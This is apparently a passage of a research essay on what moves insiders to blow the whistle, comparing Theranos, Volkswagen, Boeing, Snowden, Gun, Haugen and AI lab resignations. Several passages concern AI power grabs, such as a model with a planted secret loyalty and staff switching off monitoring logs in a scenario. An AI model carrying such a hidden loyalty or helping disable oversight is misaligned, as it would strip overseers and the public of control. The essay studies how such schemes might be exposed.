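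Most corporate frauds of this kind cheat shareholders, who may number in the thousands and are strangers to the bookkeeper who notices the false accounts. They are statistical victims, or close to it, and the harm is purely financial. Employees sometimes expose such frauds anyway, which is another sign that an insider can act without a particular victim in mind.

But a record of exposed frauds omits the frauds that stayed hidden and the witnesses who kept quiet. Employees can expose a large share of frauds even if nearly all witnesses stay silent. Suppose 40 people know about a fraud and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 55%. With only five witnesses, the chance falls to about 10%.

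Large accounting frauds tend to need many people to carry out, which helps explain why insiders so often expose them. These insiders' success is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at an AI lab where automation has left few witnesses, even if the lab's staff are just as brave.

Money may also matter a good deal. Dungan and colleagues cite Dyck, Morse and Zingales, and the Santa Barbara game, as evidence that whistleblowing rises dramatically when people stand to gain from it. They also cite an estimate that whistleblowers may seek some personal benefit in nearly half of all cases.

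This is hard to reconcile with the survey of federal employees, only 16% of whom said that a cash award would be an important reason to report. They may have understated the influence of money, since few people like to say that they would do the right thing for it. In the Santa Barbara game, where nobody had to say so, a reward made reporting much more common. Civil servants may also care less about money than most people do. Or they may have pictured a token bonus, whereas a payment large enough to replace a lost career would remove most of the cost c in the decision rule.

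The head of the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, has argued that corruption will flourish if enforcement relies on nice people with high moral values. Dungan and colleagues quote this view but disagree, because moral concerns were the best predictors in their data. The two positions are compatible, since concern for the public can determine which witnesses are tempted to speak, and the number of them who can afford to still depends on money.

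Rewards for exposing a power grab would be harder to arrange than rewards for exposing fraud. Some schemes pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, which works because fraud leaves money to recover. An employee who revealed a secret loyalty in a model before anyone used it might save a country from dictatorship without the government recovering any money. A legislature could offer a fixed payment instead, but it would have to decide what counts as a power grab before one had happened.

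## Whom insiders had in mind at Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing

Records of exposed fraud rarely show whom the insiders who spoke up were worried about. But court testimony, interviews and a congressional investigation make it possible to follow individual insiders at Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing almost month by month. Only the Theranos insiders handled anything that belonged to a particular victim before the harm occurred, and even their first complaints were about data. This differs from the usual picture, in which insiders at all three companies could see the people they were hurting.

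### Theranos: a failed check and a waiting patient

Theranos claimed it could test for a wide range of conditions with a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung joined its laboratory in 2013, straight from university, when Walgreens pharmacies were already offering the tests to the public. Before running a patient's blood on a machine, staff had to run quality-control samples with known results. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, Cheung testified against the company's founder in 2021 that the company's own machine, the Edison, failed these checks for vitamin D in November 2013, a month after she started. Under the laboratory's rules, she could not run a patient's sample on it.

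Cheung told colleagues about the problem, and it reached the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Sunny Balwani. Holmes asked how quickly they could resolve it. An employee then left out some of the data so that the machine appeared to pass, and the laboratory ran the patient's sample on it. Cheung testified that she disagreed with this.

The patient was an identifiable victim in the strict sense, whether or not Cheung knew the name. But Cheung had reported a failed check, and MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial* adds that Holmes's lawyer got her to acknowledge that the checks used control materials, not patients' blood. Someone who cared only about honest data and someone who cared only about the patient would both have objected that day, so the incident doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

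Over the following months, Cheung grew more worried about patients, though in her reported testimony she spoke of them in general terms. O'Brien, in *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns*, describes her testimony that staff would delete up to two of six data points so that a machine passed its checks, and that about a quarter of the checks on the company's machines failed in March 2014. Cheung reasoned that if a machine got known answers wrong, it couldn't be trusted when the answer was unknown. When she tested her own blood, the Edison showed a vitamin D deficiency every time, but ordinary machines did not.

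Cheung raised the problems with managers, a board member and Balwani, who asked whether she wanted to work there. She resigned in April 2014 but did not speak to outsiders until 2015, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter contacted her, a step she called "a final resort". Around the same time she began talking to federal laboratory regulators. A letter from the regulator, CMS, shows that the inspection it finished that December was partly a response to a complaint.

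Patients were no easier to identify in 2015 than they had been in 2013, so identifiability can't explain why Cheung went outside the company when she did. By then she had no one left to tell inside Theranos, she no longer depended on it for a job, and someone outside had asked her.

### Tyler Shultz and his grandfather

Tyler Shultz, Cheung's friend and colleague, began with doubts about the technology. In a PBS interview, he recalled expecting an advanced device and finding a pipette on a robotic arm. He said he started seriously raising concerns over a syphilis test the laboratory was starting to run, which he was convinced did not work. The interviewer had just asked what wrong results could do to patients, so his answer doesn't show that he was thinking first of patients at the time.

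More than 20% of the laboratory team got a false positive when they tried the syphilis test on themselves, according to *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025). "We all laughed," Shultz remembered. Shultz knew these colleagues by name, but a false result does little harm when nobody believes it. The company later validated the test anyway.

Tyler Shultz complained to executives that his own results differed from the figures in the company's validation reports, according to Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*. On 11 April 2014, after eight months at Theranos, he emailed Holmes to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Balwani replied by belittling his grasp of mathematics. Dark Daily's *Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz Celebrates Former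 CEO Elizabeth Holmes Guilty Verdict* (2022) reports that Shultz quit the day after sending the email.

In the same year, he complained under an alias to officials in New York who ran a programme for checking laboratories' accuracy. Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016) reports that this complaint made the same two charges. Neither message, as summarised, mentions a particular patient. Shultz's first concern therefore seems to have been scientific dishonesty, and the danger to patients seems to be why it mattered so much to him. That fits the prediction that principle can move insiders to report broken rules, although a complaint to a technical regulator would naturally concentrate on technical failings whatever its author felt.

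Shultz did have one particular person in mind: his grandfather George Shultz, the former secretary of state, who was a Theranos director and investor. KFF Health News describes the younger Shultz as wanting to protect patients' health and his grandfather's reputation. His grandfather was the board member he and Cheung approached together, but he sided with Holmes, and Shultz's parents urged their son to leave quietly. Shultz's concern for his grandfather gave him a reason to act but also made acting much more painful.

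These insiders may have acted without much calculation. In The Signals Network's *Deciding to Blow the Whistle*, Shultz says he was "incredibly reactive" and had no long-term strategy.

Some managers knew more about individual victims than the laboratory staff did. BloombergQuint's *Holmes Prosecutors Say Theranos Patient Complaints Reveal Fraud* describes a 2014 email in which Holmes's brother Christian, who worked in product management, asked to talk candidly with her about one of many customer complaints. He wrote that the company obviously had problems with its calcium, potassium and sodium tests. The journalist John Carreyrou later told NPR's *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018) that he had come across more than a dozen patients who had health scares because of bad results. Yet the known whistleblowers were laboratory staff, who saw failed checks, rather than the managers who handled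 customer complaints. Knowing of an identifiable victim was not enough by itself to prompt disclosure, though family loyalty is an obvious explanation in Christian Holmes's case.

The jury convicted Holmes of crimes against a different group of victims, investors. It found her guilty of one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023).

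### Volkswagen: deaths without victims

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) findings reported in Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds*. These gases contribute to ozone and fine particles, which shorten lives.

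Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2015 that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 150. That is roughly one early death for every 8,000 of the some 482,000 affected cars, and no doctor could identify the victims, even afterwards.

Outsiders caught Volkswagen. Researchers measured the exhaust of moving cars and sent the results to Volkswagen, the EPA and California's air regulator in May 2014, as one of them, John German, explains in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*. Volkswagen disputed the tests. In an October conference call described in the Qatar Tribune, its representatives offered a recall to update the software, and the regulators let the 2015 diesels go on sale. California tested recalled cars the following May and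 found they still exceeded the emissions limit.

Stuart Johnson, who ran Volkswagen's engineering and environmental office in the United States and had taken part in the October call, finally told the regulators about the defeat device. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) reports that Alberto Ayala, a senior official at the California regulator, confirmed Johnson was the first person to reveal it to the agency. Johnson did so in August 2015, a few days before the company was scheduled to meet the regulator. According to Cheers and Gears, he was disobeying orders from his superiors.

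Ayala's account means that no employee told the California regulator before the road tests, or in the 15 months after it received the results. An employee may still have tipped off a journalist or another government earlier, though no such tip seems to have become public.

Johnson's reasons for speaking are much less clear. Jack Ewing, the journalist whose book identified him, said that the documents gave the feeling that Johnson "always felt queasy about the whole situation". This is Ewing's inference, and the queasiness could have come from concern about public health, dislike of lying to officials he dealt with regularly, or fear of prosecution. By August the regulators were also close to finding out for themselves, and approval of the 2016 models had stalled, so silence had become riskier for Johnson and less useful to the company.

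Two other employees are known to have told someone in authority, in both cases a chief executive. The Truth About Cars' *Ex-Volkswagen CEO Learned of Emissions Cheating a Month Before Board, Report Claims* (2017) reports that one of them, a quality officer, says he admitted to Martin Winterkorn in the summer of 2015 that the company had "cheated" in America. Winterkorn had telephoned him to demand an explanation for the delay in certification. The other contacted Winterkorn's successor after the scandal had broken, according to a German magazine report described by Fortune (2015).

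### Other reasons for Volkswagen's silence

The lack of identifiable victims could explain why nobody spoke sooner, but so could several other features of the case:

- Few people may have known. German told the International Business Times that the failed recall made sense to him only if the cheating involved a relatively small part of the company. This is an outsider's guess.
- Many of those who did know were implicated. An engineer who exposed the software might have been confessing to writing it, and staff who dealt with regulators would have had to admit that they had misled them. An account posted on Dailymotion describes employees trying to cover their tracks once they heard that regulators knew, which suggests that they feared punishment.
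- Volkswagen had a reputation for autocratic management. Johnson had to disobey orders to speak, and perhaps few of his colleagues were willing to.
- Germany had no general law protecting whistleblowers until 2023. This can't explain the silence of staff in the United States, where protections were stronger.

Complicity seems the most convincing of these explanations, because it applied in both countries and grew with every false answer to the regulators.

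The case also shows that a clear offence doesn't guarantee disclosure. The cars broke a written limit, and an insider could have proved this with a test on an ordinary road, but the staff kept quiet for about seven years.

### Boeing before the first crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Some insiders had known about weaknesses in MCAS, and others only about problems in the factory.

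The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) examines the first group. Several were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows to check aircraft on its behalf. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about bad sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not tell the FAA. Four knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

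These employees could easily imagine a crash, and informing the regulator was part of their role. The passengers at risk were statistical victims, so the employees' silence outside the company fits the idea that insiders need someone particular to worry about. But pressure at work may also have kept them silent. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also notes that not every failure to inform the FAA broke the agency's rules.

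Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, knew nothing about MCAS. On 9 June 2018, he emailed the head of the 737 programme to warn that exhausted workers under pressure to meet the schedule were skipping established procedures. He feared they were building hidden hazards into the aircraft, and he recommended stopping the production line. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he recalls repeating the advice in person on 18 July and pointing out that the military had stopped operations over lesser problems. The executive replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation.

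No MAX had crashed, so Pierson was trying to protect people whom nobody could yet identify. But he also wrote in his email that for the first time in his life he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". Thinking of his relatives may have made a risk to unidentified people feel real, though they were not identifiable victims themselves, since nothing had determined that they would board a defective aircraft.

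He did not take the warning outside Boeing. He retired early, on 1 August, mainly because he thought management was not taking the problems seriously, and asked colleagues to monitor them.

### Boeing after the crashes

Pierson raised his concerns with Boeing again after the first crash. He telephoned repeatedly, and in December he wrote to the chief executive, mentioning the families of the 189 dead and saying he wanted to make sure it never happened again. He spoke to the company's lawyers in January. In February he wrote to the board that he didn't want to "wake up one morning and hear about another tragedy", and asked it to share his concerns with accident investigators and the FAA.

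For more than four months after the first crash, when there were already identifiable victims, he raised his concerns only within Boeing. Two days after the second crash, he told the board that he would contact the regulators, who were slow to respond. That June, his lawyer took the matter to the head of the National Transportation Safety Board in *Whistleblower Information Regarding Boeing 737 Production Concerns and 737 MAX Crashes* (Havian, 2019). The agency answered that his concerns fell outside its investigations. He testified to Congress in December.

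The crashes clearly affected Pierson. They gave him identifiable victims to think about, but also evidence that the factory's aircraft might be dangerous. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that a factory is producing dangerously defective aircraft, and that a new aircraft is 20 times as likely to crash if the factory is doing so. After one crash, the manager should put the chance at about 51%, and after a second at about 95%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how someone who felt nothing for the individual dead could still have good reason to become more insistent after each crash.

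Boeing told KIRO 7 that the suggested link between production problems and the crashes was "completely unfounded". If Boeing is right, the deaths that spurred Pierson on did not result from the problems he was reporting.

Deaths also change who will listen to insiders. Within days of the second crash, the House committee opened its investigation and set up a whistleblower hotline, which many people contacted. In June 2020, a Boeing engineer wrote to a Senate committee about a backup airspeed system he had wanted for the 737, which management had rejected over cost and pilot training. He said that in 2015 his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

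In the decision rule, this raises q, the chance that speaking prevents harm, rather than w, the weight on the victims. An engineer who had always cared about passengers might have waited to speak until someone with power cared too. There may be no such moment in a power grab, because by the time the public sees victims, the new rulers could control the bodies that would have investigated.

### Did disclosure follow identifiability?

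| Insider | Whom the insider could picture | First known warning inside | First known disclosure outside | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erika Cheung, Theranos | Patients whose samples the laboratory ran | November 2013 | 2015 | She had left, and a reporter had contacted her |
| Tyler Shultz, Theranos | Patients, and his grandfather's reputation | By April 2014 | 2014 | His results did not match the company's figures |
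| Stuart Johnson, Volkswagen | No one in particular | Unknown | August 2015 | Regulators were close to discovering the device |
| Ed Pierson, Boeing | Future passengers and his family, then the dead | June 2018 | March 2019 | A second aircraft had crashed, and the board had not replied |

Disclosure was quickest at Theranos, which had the most identifiable victims, slower at Boeing, whose victims became identifiable only after a crash, and slowest at Volkswagen, whose victims were the least identifiable. The identifiable victim effect predicts this order, but three cases would fall into it one time in six even if identifiability had no influence.

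The cases also differed in many other ways. Cheung and Shultz were junior employees who had been at Theranos for less than a year and had not designed the machines. Johnson had represented his company in its dispute with regulators. Pierson was a retired naval officer who had already left Boeing when he went to the authorities. The harms took very different lengths of time to appear. Any of these differences could produce the same order.

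Changes within each case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because the company and often the person stay the same. These changes give little support to the idea that identifiable victims prompt disclosure. Cheung became more willing to go outside Theranos, although the victims she had in mind stayed the same. Pierson warned Boeing before anyone had died, and he kept his warnings inside the company for months after the first crash killed 189 people. The Theranos managers who heard from customers were not the people who alerted regulators. The second Boeing crash is the best support for the idea, but by then Pierson also had the strongest evidence and the least reason to trust Boeing.

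Insiders' accounts of their motives are not decisive either. Most of the statements about patients and passengers come from trials, hearings and interviews years later, when everyone knew who had been hurt. The public messages from the time are more about failed checks, tired workers and broken procedures.

Like any record of exposed wrongdoing, these three scandals leave out companies whose employees could picture every victim and still said nothing.

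## Disclosures about surveillance, war and social media

The harm at Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing was physical. Edward Snowden, Katharine Gun and Frances Haugen disclosed harms that would affect whole populations, were partly political, or had not happened yet. Players in laboratory games also report wrongdoing when no particular victim stands out, but they risk a few dollars, whereas Snowden and Gun risked prison.

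### Snowden and "turnkey tyranny"

Snowden was a 29-year-old contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In 2013 he gave journalists secret documents showing, among other things, that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

In his first interview, transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), Edward Snowden described a harm that was already happening and another that might come later. He said the NSA gathered everyone's communications by default. Only policy limited what officials did with them, he said, so a new leader could cite a crisis and "flip the switch". By then nobody would be able to oppose it, and the result would be "turnkey tyranny".

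An AI lab power grab could develop in much the same way. People build a system capable of controlling a population, its owners stay mostly within the rules for years, and the victims are whoever lives under the person who eventually misuses it. But Snowden could point to an intrusion already affecting millions of people as well as to the tyranny he predicted, while an engineer worried about an executive's unmonitored access to a model might have only a prediction.

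Snowden often spoke of the public as "you". He told viewers that even if you do nothing wrong, you may fall under suspicion because of "a wrong call", and officials can then search through every friend and decision in your past. This imagined person is still a statistical victim. It's unclear whether Snowden thought this way in private or was just trying to make viewers care.

*Edward Snowden* (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013) reports that Snowden had come across an identifiable victim some years earlier. The CIA posted him to Geneva in 2007. He claimed that its operatives there got a Swiss banker drunk and encouraged him to drive home, then offered to help after the banker's arrest so that they could recruit him. Snowden called the incident formative, and he first considered exposing secrets while in Geneva.

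Edward Snowden kept quiet while at the CIA, partly because he hoped Barack Obama's election would bring reform and partly because "most of the secrets the CIA has are about people, not machines and systems", and he didn't want to endanger anyone. This concern for particular people largely stopped being a reason for silence when he moved to an agency whose secrets were about systems. An AI researcher might likewise find it easier to reveal a secret loyalty in a model than the identity of a spy, though technical details can be dangerous too.

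Other identifiable people made it harder for Snowden to speak out. During many hours of interviews, he became emotional only when he talked about what his choice might do to his family, many of whom worked for the government. If he had decided based on his feelings for particular people, he might well have stayed at home in Hawaii.

This doesn't show that he was indifferent to the banker. A drunk-driving arrest is a small harm compared with the surveillance of millions of people, and he had four more years of experience and disappointment by the time he acted.

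### Principle, timing and officials' lies

Snowden told Greenwald and colleagues that the government had "granted itself power it is not entitled to". This complaint is close to Near and Miceli's idea of an illegitimate practice, which need not be a crime. He also called his decision self-interested, because he didn't want to live in a world without privacy. That suggests he counted himself among the victims, though it is hard to believe literally of someone who gave up a comfortable life and expected to be a fugitive.

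In the televised interview, he said that a person who saw what they had helped build might accept any risk, and that "it doesn't matter what the outcome is" as long as the public gets to decide. In the decision rule, this corresponds to a large m, the value of acting rightly whatever the result. But he also said his greatest fear was that nothing would change, so he evidently cared about q, the chance that speaking prevents harm.

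He also concluded, Greenwald and colleagues report, that the surveillance would soon be irrevocable, and after that it was only a matter of time before he acted. A distant harm can therefore feel urgent if the chance to prevent it is about to disappear.

Snowden has stressed official dishonesty more than any other motive. In an online question session on 17 June 2013, which Common Dreams (2013) reprinted, he said that there was "no single moment" when he decided and that a "continuing litany of lies" from senior officials to Congress had compelled him. He singled out James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who had denied at a Senate hearing that March that the NSA was "wittingly" collecting data on millions of Americans. In a German television interview in January 2014, as DW reported, Snowden described Clapper's testimony as "sort of the breaking point".

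Clapper's office denied that he had lied. ODNI's *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* (2014) says that the question surprised Clapper and that he was thinking about the content of Americans' communications.

The House Intelligence Committee disputed the story on other grounds, reporting that Snowden began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, eight months before Clapper testified and a few weeks after a conflict with NSA managers. The committee portrayed him as a disgruntled employee and said most of the documents he took had nothing to do with privacy.

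Snowden began copying files before Clapper testified, so the testimony can't have prompted him to start. The dates are still consistent with the explanation he gave in June 2013, which was about a series of lies, because he could have copied files long before he decided to release them. That earlier account is probably the better guide to his motives.

The committee was not neutral either. Aftergood (2016), in *Sorting Through the Snowden Aftermath*, points out that the leaks exposed failures in Congress's own oversight of surveillance, and reports that the journalist Barton Gellman found several apparent errors in the committee's published summary. But Aftergood agrees that the disclosures went well beyond an act of conscience. Concern for the public's privacy may explain why Snowden decided to leak, but may not account for all the material he released.

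The lies gave Snowden a named official who had made a particular statement on a particular day, which mass surveillance by itself did not. He could also appeal to a competing oath. At an event that Benton's *Snowden* summarises, he said he had sworn to defend the Constitution, not to keep secrets. This is much like the "larger loyalty" to society that Waytz and colleagues describe.

The Nation's *Edward Snowden and Laura Poitras Receive the Ridenhour Prize for Truth-Telling* recounts Snowden's conclusion that without documents the system would brush him off and probably punish him. An AI lab employee who has noticed only a gap in the logs has no comparable documents to publish.

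### Gun and a war that had not begun

Katharine Gun was a Mandarin translator at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. On 31 January 2003 she received an email in which the NSA asked for help spying on diplomats at the United Nations. Spyscape's *True Spies* lists their countries as Mexico, Chile, Pakistan, Angola, Cameroon and Guinea, all of which had seats on the Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted a second UN resolution as legal cover for invading Iraq. Gun leaked the email, and the *Observer* printed it on its front page.

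The diplomats were identifiable victims, because anyone could have looked up who represented Chile. But Gun gave as her motive a far larger harm, whose victims could not be named. The headline of an interview quotes her as saying *'It was about the potential slaughter of citizens'* (2011). Those citizens were statistical victims of a war that might not happen.

She said this eight years later, when everyone knew how badly the war had gone, so hindsight may have influenced her choice of words. But the timing of the leak supports her account, because she acted while the Security Council was still undecided. Martin Bright, one of the journalists who broke the story, writes in *The woman who nearly stopped the war* that she believed revealing the request could avert the war. In Spyscape's account, she recalls thinking the information was "explosive enough to derail the potential invasion".

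Gun saw the email before the invasion, when others could still decide against war. The chance to prevent the war may have motivated her as a waiting patient might motivate a laboratory worker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thought the leak had one chance in 1,000 of stopping a war that would otherwise kill 100,000 people. On average, leaking would then save 100 lives. If she gave each stranger only a tenth of full weight, that would still count for as much as saving ten people she cared about fully. A small chance of success can therefore be worth a great deal when the harm is large and lies entirely in the future.

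Wood (2019), in *Katharine Gun*, recounts that George W. Bush and Tony Blair invaded without getting the second resolution they had thought crucial to Blair's political survival. Just Security notes that the leak contributed to protests in Britain but that the bombing soon overshadowed the news.

An insider at an AI lab is unlikely to have a deadline as clear as Gun's. The public knew that the Security Council faced a choice and roughly when the war would start. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, no vote is pending when employees switch off the logs, and nobody outside the company knows there is a decision to make.

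Gun's background may also have influenced her disclosure. In an interview published by ZNetwork, she said the "us" versus "them" atmosphere at GCHQ was hard for someone who had spent her formative years falling in love with another culture. She was a Mandarin linguist, so that culture was presumably not that of Iraq or any of the six countries. If her background did influence her, it probably weakened her loyalty to the agency rather than tying her to the victims.

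### Haugen and the teenagers

Frances Haugen, a former project manager at Facebook, leaked internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what American companies tell investors. That October, she told a Senate subcommittee that she believed the company's products "harm children, stoke division, weaken our democracy and much more", and spoke of a threat to people and nations across the globe (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). In December, she also cited harm to national security in her testimony to a House subcommittee (Haugen, 2021, *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen*).

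She put children first at both hearings. The Senate hearing was about children, as the title of its official record shows (Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023)), so she might have chosen the order to suit it. But she kept the same order at the House hearing, which was called "Holding Big Tech Accountable". She may have done so because children were her main concern, or because she had learned by then what legislators responded to.

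Lawmakers described the harm more concretely than Haugen did. In his office's press release *Blumenthal Questions Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen*, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, mentions teenagers "bullied into suicidal thoughts" and the genocide of ethnic minorities in Myanmar before political division. *Schakowsky Statement on Facebook Whistleblower Testimony* (2021), from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office, also soon mentions teenagers who "suffered depression and worse" on Instagram, which Facebook owns.

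These phrases replace a population with a smaller group that is easier to picture, but they still don't identify a particular victim. As with Volkswagen's exhaust, research usually can't show which teenager would have been well without the app. Teenagers do have other advantages in a hearing, since they are young, many legislators have children, and the harm can be physical.

This suggests that identifiable victims may matter more to the people who receive a disclosure than to the insider who makes it. Someone warning of a power grab has no obvious equivalent of the depressed teenager to put first. An insider who cares fully about anonymous citizens may still stay silent because they expect that legislators won't care. In the decision rule, the lack of an identifiable victim would then lower q without changing w, the weight the insider gives to the people harmed.

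Haugen also had documents, and her accusation didn't depend on anyone's view of democracy. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) quotes her testimony that Facebook had "repeatedly misled the public" about its own research, including research on children's safety and on how well its AI systems worked. A securities regulator can investigate whether a company misled investors, though it can't punish the company for stoking division. An AI lab employee who can't prove that a chief executive is planning a coup might be able to prove that the company lied about who can use its models without monitoring.

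### The colleagues who stayed silent

Snowden, Gun and Haugen are famous because they spoke and other people listened. Gun might easily have remained unknown. According to Vice, she heard nothing for a while after leaking the email and wondered whether reporters had decided it was fake. If the *Observer* had dropped the story, she would have taken the same risk for the same reasons, but nobody would cite her as an example.

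The harder problem is that people who knew the same secrets and kept them seldom explain why. Bright writes that Gun received the NSA's request along with "many of her colleagues". Those colleagues had the same document and deadline and, like her, could not name a victim, yet Gun is the only one publicly known to have leaked the document. Some may have approved of the request, ignored it, complained internally or been too frightened to act.

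Little is known about Snowden's colleagues. In *Edward Snowden’s Written Testimony to the European Parliament*, Snowden (2014) said he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, none of whom did anything. Some kindly warned him not to "rock the boat", and others suggested he leave the matter to someone else. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that he had raised concerns about legality or morality with any official, although it acknowledged that he had contacted oversight staff about his difficulty understanding the safeguards.

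Snowden's accounts of what colleagues thought also differ, though he may have been describing different people. In The Nation's report, he says that many NSA technicians shared his alarm but regarded internal complaints as worse than useless. In The National Memo's *Snowden*, he recalls that colleagues did not seem shocked by Clapper's testimony, and compares them to a frog in slowly heating water. Frightened or discouraged colleagues might have spoken if they had a safer and more effective way to do so, but those who had stopped noticing anything wrong would not have used it.

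Nobody can tell from the whistleblowers' accounts alone which of their motives made the difference, because colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same motives. Suppose that 1,000 people learn of an abuse, four disclose it, and all four say that officials' lies drove them to it. If the other 996 were just as angry about the lies, anger doesn't explain why those four spoke. If only 96 of the others were angry, then 4% of the angry witnesses disclosed and none of the rest did, so anger looks important.

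The cases also don't show how often people who see something worth disclosing go on to disclose it. CPJ's *The Obama Administration and the Press* (2013) counts eight people, including Snowden, whom the US government had prosecuted under the Espionage Act since 2009 for allegedly leaking secrets to the press. Columbia Journalism Review puts the number of federal employees and contractors with security clearances at more than four million. That makes roughly one prosecution for every 500,000 people, but most of the four million had probably seen nothing worth disclosing. If 1% had, the figure would be one in 5,000, and if only 400 people had, it would be one in 50. The count also omits anyone who leaked without getting caught or complained through official channels, and some of the eight may have leaked for reasons other than exposing wrongdoing.

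Researchers can find silent witnesses and compare them with whistleblowers, which can help show what distinguishes the two groups. In *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, an interview from India Environment Portal, a researcher describes a study of 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had observed wrongdoing and said nothing. These numbers don't show that 64% of witnesses speak, because the researchers may have found whistleblowers more easily than silent observers. The study also found that 69% of those who reported internally and about 84% of those who reported externally lost their jobs or had to resign or retire, which would be enough reason for many people to keep quiet.

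For a similar study of Gun's case, researchers would have to trace everyone else who received the email of 31 January 2003. They would need to ask the recipients whether they thought the request was wrong, whom they pictured being hurt, whether they believed a leak could stop the war, and whether they assumed somebody else would act.

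## AI lab staff who warned of catastrophe

Since 2024, several AI lab employees have publicly warned of their fear that their employers will build AI systems nobody can control, and some think those systems could kill everyone. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but the victims would clearly be everyone alive, so the share of the group harmed, which mattered most in Jenni and Loewenstein's studies, would be 100%.

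### The 2024 letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks of their employers' work. One organiser was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring and later led the AI Futures Project. He told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AI that can do anything a human can.

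The signatories revealed few facts. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but the signatories may also have had little to reveal, because what they feared had not happened yet.

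### What Jacob Coxon said

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

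*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reprints a post in which Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff had, but carried on because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right about Anthropic, people can fully grasp that a technology might do enormous harm to people they will never meet and still work on it.

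According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as writing that the endgame "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (a workplace messaging service). This complaint about legitimacy is the part of his message closest to a warning about a power grab, but he was criticising something the companies do openly.

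Coxon resigned in protest. He acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what industry leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He also did not accuse Anthropic of a particular offence. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (described by Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).

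Some of the private fear was already public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had said days earlier that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. Coxon added that senior people were more frightened than they sounded, but he did not name them.

Journalists called him a whistleblower anyway. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) covers his October appearance before the New York City Council, where he called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes". He might qualify as one under Near and Miceli's definition, since a reckless race could count as an immoral practice and legislators may be able to do something about it. But the public already knew about the race, so his resignation is weak evidence about whether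 insiders will disclose a secret.

### What he gave up

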